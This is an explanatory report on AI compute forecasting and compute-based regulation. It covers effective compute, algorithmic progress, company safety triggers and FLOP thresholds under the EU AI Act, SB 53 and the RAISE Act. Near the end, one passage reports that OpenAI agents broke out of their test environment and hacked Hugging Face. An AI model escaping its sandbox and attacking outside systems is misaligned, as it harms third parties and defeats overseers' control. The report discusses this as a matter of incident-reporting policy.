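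Developers have since gone well past the lifetime anchor. Epoch AI lists Google's FLAN at 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP in September 2021 and PaLM at 2.5 × 10^24 the following April. Even with Carlsmith's highest estimate for the brain, 10^17 FLOP/s, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's total. So with the algorithms of 2021 to 2025, as much arithmetic as a brain does before adulthood was not enough to transform the economy. Carlsmith's estimate could still be right, since a language model begins without evolved structure and learns from text instead of from living in the world. No developer has been able to test the higher anchors, which are far above today's runs (10^31 FLOP is 20,000 times Grok 4's total).

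Cotra's more recent forecasts use the length of software tasks AI agents can complete, rather than FLOP, to measure progress. Length is the number of hours a human expert would need. In January 2026, her median prediction was that by the end of the year agents would be able to complete 24-hour tasks about half the time. By March, a new Claude model had reached about 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

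### Effective compute

The anchors are stated in FLOP at the efficiency of 2020, so comparing them with a later run requires an exchange rate between old and new algorithms. Forecasters call the converted figure effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency factor

The efficiency factor is 1 at a reference date and rises as researchers learn to get the same result from fewer operations. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI introduced the idea in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They retrained later image classifiers, stopped each one when it matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the operations. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so the number required had halved every 16 months. They multiplied a 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth in compute, and estimated that the effective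 compute of the largest experiments had grown 7.5 million-fold.

Anson Ho and colleagues made the standard estimate for language models in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). Retraining old models was impractical, so they collected more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023. They then fitted a version of Hoffmann's law in which each parameter and token counts for more every year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

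A halving every eight months is close to a tripling of efficiency every year. If efficiency triples yearly, a result that took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 takes this much in 2026:

10^26 FLOP ÷ 3^3 = 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

At the ends of the interval, the requirement after three years would be 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP with a 14-month halving time and 6.8 × 10^23 with a 5-month one, a 25-fold difference. In the Bio Anchors example above, replacing Cotra's halving time with eight months moves the crossing point from 2035 to 2028. That comparison favors the faster rate, however, because Ho and colleagues measured how quickly the compute requirement fell for levels of loss that models had already reached. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists this among the weaknesses of effective compute, since progress may reduce the compute needed for old capabilities faster than it makes new ones possible.

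### Whether one factor is enough

The formula assumes that an improvement helps equally at every scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues disputed this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Most of the innovations they tested helped equally at all scales, but together these gave less than a tenfold gain, about 10% of the total improvement at 2023 levels of compute. They estimated by extrapolation that 88% of the total (on a logarithmic scale) came from two changes that help more in larger runs. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, and the other was the move from Kaplan's balance of parameters and text to Hoffmann's.

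Such a change makes the loss fall faster as compute grows, so the gap between the old and new curves widens and no single number describes it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented figures in which mixture-of-experts might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. The measured rate of progress then depends on which old algorithm is used as the reference, and part of the apparent improvement in algorithms comes from using more compute. Davidson thinks the distortion is small in practice, since AI companies probably compare each method with the one they were using a few months before, at nearly the same scale. That would reduce the distortion in a company's internal figures more than in a trend that goes back to 2012.

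Small experiments do show slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained model designs from 2019 to 2025 on public datasets from the same period, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, whereas tripling every year would have given more than 700-fold. Patel and Han scored their models on benchmarks instead of loss, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but Gundlach's result implies that the rate should be lower at small scale. Most of the gain in these experiments came from better text, so "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for it.

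Forecasters still use the single factor because they lack a better one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how much effective compute an automated programmer would need and calculates when developers will have it, much as Bio Anchors did. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) bases the requirement on how AI performs now, such as how much it speeds up software engineers, instead of on biology. By November the group had concluded that AI was accelerating its own development sooner than they had expected, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI better than the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

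### Effective compute in safety policies

AI companies adopted effective compute to decide when to test a model for dangerous abilities. A new algorithm could make a model much more capable without using more FLOP, so a trigger based on raw compute might miss it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set the step at twofold the same year, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework aimed for sixfold in 2024. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both dropped their fixed steps when they revised these documents in early 2025. Anthropic still had its fourfold step that May, and a second trigger for six months' worth of improvements made after the main training.

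Companies can estimate effective compute from a scaling law by measuring a new model's loss and calculating how many FLOP the reference method would have needed to reach it. Late in 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss figures directly and discussed using loss to set limits on development. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss, measured on its own code, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The trend in publicly known training compute has no comparable acceleration.

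Published loss figures also exclude gains from reinforcement learning, because they describe models before that stage of training (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss before reinforcement learning, so an effective-compute figure calculated from loss would have rated them about equal. Yet Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The scores appear to be on Epoch AI's index, where the best models without such reasoning training had been gaining about 6 points a year.

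## FLOP thresholds in law: how they apply and how well they work

Legislators use training compute to pick out the models that need a closer look, much as AI companies used effective compute. However, the laws count raw FLOP, without adjusting for better algorithms. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set the first such threshold in the United States, and President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

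| Law | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Applies since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
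| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, outside audits | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports, plus a published safety framework if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Published safety framework and incident reports | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 |

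Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because a threshold based on size and cost could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous. A year later he signed *California SB 53* (2025), which has the same compute threshold but lighter duties. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

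### A total for models and a speed for clusters

The executive order set one threshold as a total and another as a speed. A developer had to report a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and the owner of a computing cluster had to report the cluster if it could perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would train a reportable model in less than two weeks:

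10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days

At 40% utilization it would take about 29 days. The same cluster at full speed would reach the 10^23 threshold for biological models in 17 minutes.

The order didn't specify the numeric precision at which to measure a cluster's speed. About 101,000 H100s reach 10^20 operations per second by their 16-bit rating, but half as many reach it by their 8-bit rating. The threshold for models doesn't have this problem, since each operation counts once at any precision. The order counted both integer and floating-point operations, and California kept that wording in SB 53.

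### Taking a model through the EU rules

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Read literally, this definition is broader than the usual count because it includes assignments, which may only copy a number into memory. It is narrower than the American wording because it leaves out integer arithmetic. In practice, the Commission accepts the usual count. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers use either the 6ND rule or the hardware method, and neither counts copying.

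A developer first has to work out whether the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply. The Commission presumes that they do if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. It based this number on eight models with roughly one billion parameters, whose training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. But a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train and can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can be. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases.

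The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced and therefore poses "systemic risk". The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main training run starts, since they have to reserve the chips by then. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining the method. If it is below, the developer must keep tracking the total while the model is in development or use. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, likewise proposed that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to the main run.

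The total must include all the computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. Fine-tuning counts, and so does generating synthetic training data that is not public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the operations for all 100 count. The total excludes failed experiments, safety tests and forward passes repeated to save memory. It also excludes training a separate model to score attempts in reinforcement learning, and training the larger "parent" model in distillation, where a small model learns from a large one's outputs.

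These rules can determine whether a model falls above or below the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. An earlier model of the same size generated 10 trillion tokens, and the developer included one trillion of them in the 15 trillion.

Training: 6 × 10^11 × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

Generating the text: 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

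The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is over the threshold. Counting only the text the developer kept would give 9.2 × 10^24, just under it.

The attempts that a model generates in reinforcement learning appear to fall under the same rule. Reflection's model Beam took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in its main training, a third of the 10^25 threshold. The chips that Reflection used for reinforcement learning could have performed at most 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP in four weeks. If they averaged 12% of that peak, Beam's total would reach the threshold.

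The Commission accepts any method the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model whose true total is 1.04 × 10^25. Checking a declared figure is harder than calculating one. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two counting methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters, which might also reveal undeclared runs.

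A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, but must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores. The Commission also considers how far the model is above the threshold. Because the Commission compares a model with the best ones at the time, developers of models just above 10^25 FLOP should find this argument easier to make each year. Safety measures do not rebut the presumption, since the Commission regards them as ways of managing the risk. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer must then wait at least six months to ask for a reassessment.

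A company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the cutoff for modifying it is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or about nine million H100-hours at 40% utilization. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original training compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. In 2025 the Commission thought few modifications would be large enough to pass the cutoff, but reinforcement learning on the scale of Beam's could make them more common.

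The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

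### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that regulators need an inexpensive way to decide which models to examine, and that training compute was the best measure available. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, called the existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail.

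Heim and Koessler's first argument was that a developer can calculate training compute and an outsider, such as a cloud provider, can check it without seeing the model. Hooker doubted that the count was so straightforward, because developers train models in several stages and the rules don't always specify which ones to include. A disagreement over whether to count repeated operations supports her. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, argues in *Measuring Training Compute* that operations repeated to save memory should not count because they don't make the model more capable. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would include them, because it counts all the compute a project uses except for existing open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. Repeating the forward pass can add a third to the operations, so the choice could decide whether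 a model near the threshold crosses it, but it matters much less for a model at five times the threshold.

A stronger argument for using compute is that developers can estimate how many FLOP a training run will take before it starts, when there is no model to test. Hooker objected that researchers cannot predict which abilities will appear at a given scale, so an early FLOP estimate does not measure how dangerous the model will be. This is a serious objection to banning models above a certain size, but a weaker one to making developers notify a regulator, which is reasonable as long as larger models are more likely to need examination.

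The main disagreement is over how well compute tracks capability. Heim and Koessler relied on the scaling laws, while Hooker pointed to small models that outperformed much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B (2024), which beat Falcon 180B (2023). By the 6ND rule, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon about 3.8 × 10^24, five times as much. Scaling laws hold for one training method at a time, but a legal threshold applies to models from different years and developers. If training efficiency triples every year, as is usually estimated, it rose ninefold in the two years after the AI Act entered into force in August 2024.

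Hooker also argued that developers can improve a model in ways that the FLOP count doesn't capture. One is distillation, because the EU's counting rules let a developer exclude the FLOP that went into the parent model. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which covered some distilled models regardless of their own training compute. Another is to let a finished model compute for longer on each question, which improves its answers without adding any training FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the Act, but developers now also depend on distillation, synthetic data and later training for reasoning. Heim has accepted much of this. The Joint Research Centre study he co-authored lists the weakening link between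 pre-training compute and capabilities as the first challenge for thresholds, but still calls compute the best proxy available before release.

Both sides agree that compute is an imperfect measure of risk and that regulators should update the thresholds and use other evidence too. Heim and Koessler did not want a FLOP count to determine which safety measures a developer must take, and Hooker proposed thresholds that change as the field does, combined with other indicators of risk. Whether a threshold is a good enough filter depends mostly on the dangerous models it misses, because no evaluation takes place to reveal the mistake. When it catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money but can show that the model is harmless. The EU can partly remedy missed cases by designating models below the threshold, but the Commission first has to learn that such a model deserves attention.

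### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

In December, alongside Kaplan's loss figures, Anthropic stated that most of its 2026 Claude models took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train and that many took considerably less. According to backslashN's post and the replies to it, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that some of the models within that limit had "pushed the frontier of capabilities" and that the figure included reinforcement learning and other later training. By that count, most of the year's Claude models are not "frontier models" under SB 53, and Anthropic could release them without the transparency report that the law requires for frontier models. The law probably still covers Anthropic as a developer, because its largest models may well have taken more than 10^26 FLOP.

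This is good evidence for Hooker's claim that the relation between compute and capability keeps shifting. A threshold meant for models more powerful than any that existed in 2023 now misses some of the best models of 2026. It is weaker evidence against using any compute threshold, since one of 10^25 FLOP would cover any of these models that took more than a tenth of Anthropic's stated maximum. But a lower threshold would eventually have to be reduced too. Vladimir_Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since then had cut the compute needed by a factor of about three, so a developer could now match it with 10^26 FLOP.

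Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for federal legislation on AI safety, with a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, objected on 30 November that this was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models. He argued that compliance costs would fall hardest on smaller firms and independent developers, giving large laboratories an advantage (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

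The factor of 100 depends on which models count as leading. The largest run in Epoch AI's public list, Grok 4, used 50 times 10^25 FLOP, and the Claude models in Anthropic's disclosure used at most 10 times that threshold. Some of the systems that Sacks would leave out are therefore close to the frontier in ability, even if they are far from it in FLOP. His point about cost applies better to small companies than to individuals. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about seven million H100-hours at 40% utilization, or $14 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Few independent developers can spend that much on one model, but a company like Reflection can. Congress could protect such companies with a revenue test like the one in SB 53, but that test would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model from the stricter duties.

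The right number also depends on what legislators want the threshold to do. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so it should rise as more developers pass it. A legislature that wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability should instead lower it over time, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that the ability requires. The AI Act follows the first approach, since it defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission can adjust the 10^25 figure without a new law. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 was closer to the second, because he worried about what small models might be able to do.

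Even a well-chosen compute threshold does not determine what a developer has to report. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California found the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That threshold probably concerns harm rather than FLOP, since SB 53 defines reportable incidents largely by death, injury or a raised risk of catastrophe. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP would bring more models under the law but would not change that definition.

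In November California published recommendations that rely less on model size. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's announcement, lists baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, broader incident reporting, and state authority to order an emergency shutdown. The state would also gain the power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. A regulator would have to look at how a company does its research to detect this, because a model's FLOP count doesn't show whether people or AI systems designed it.
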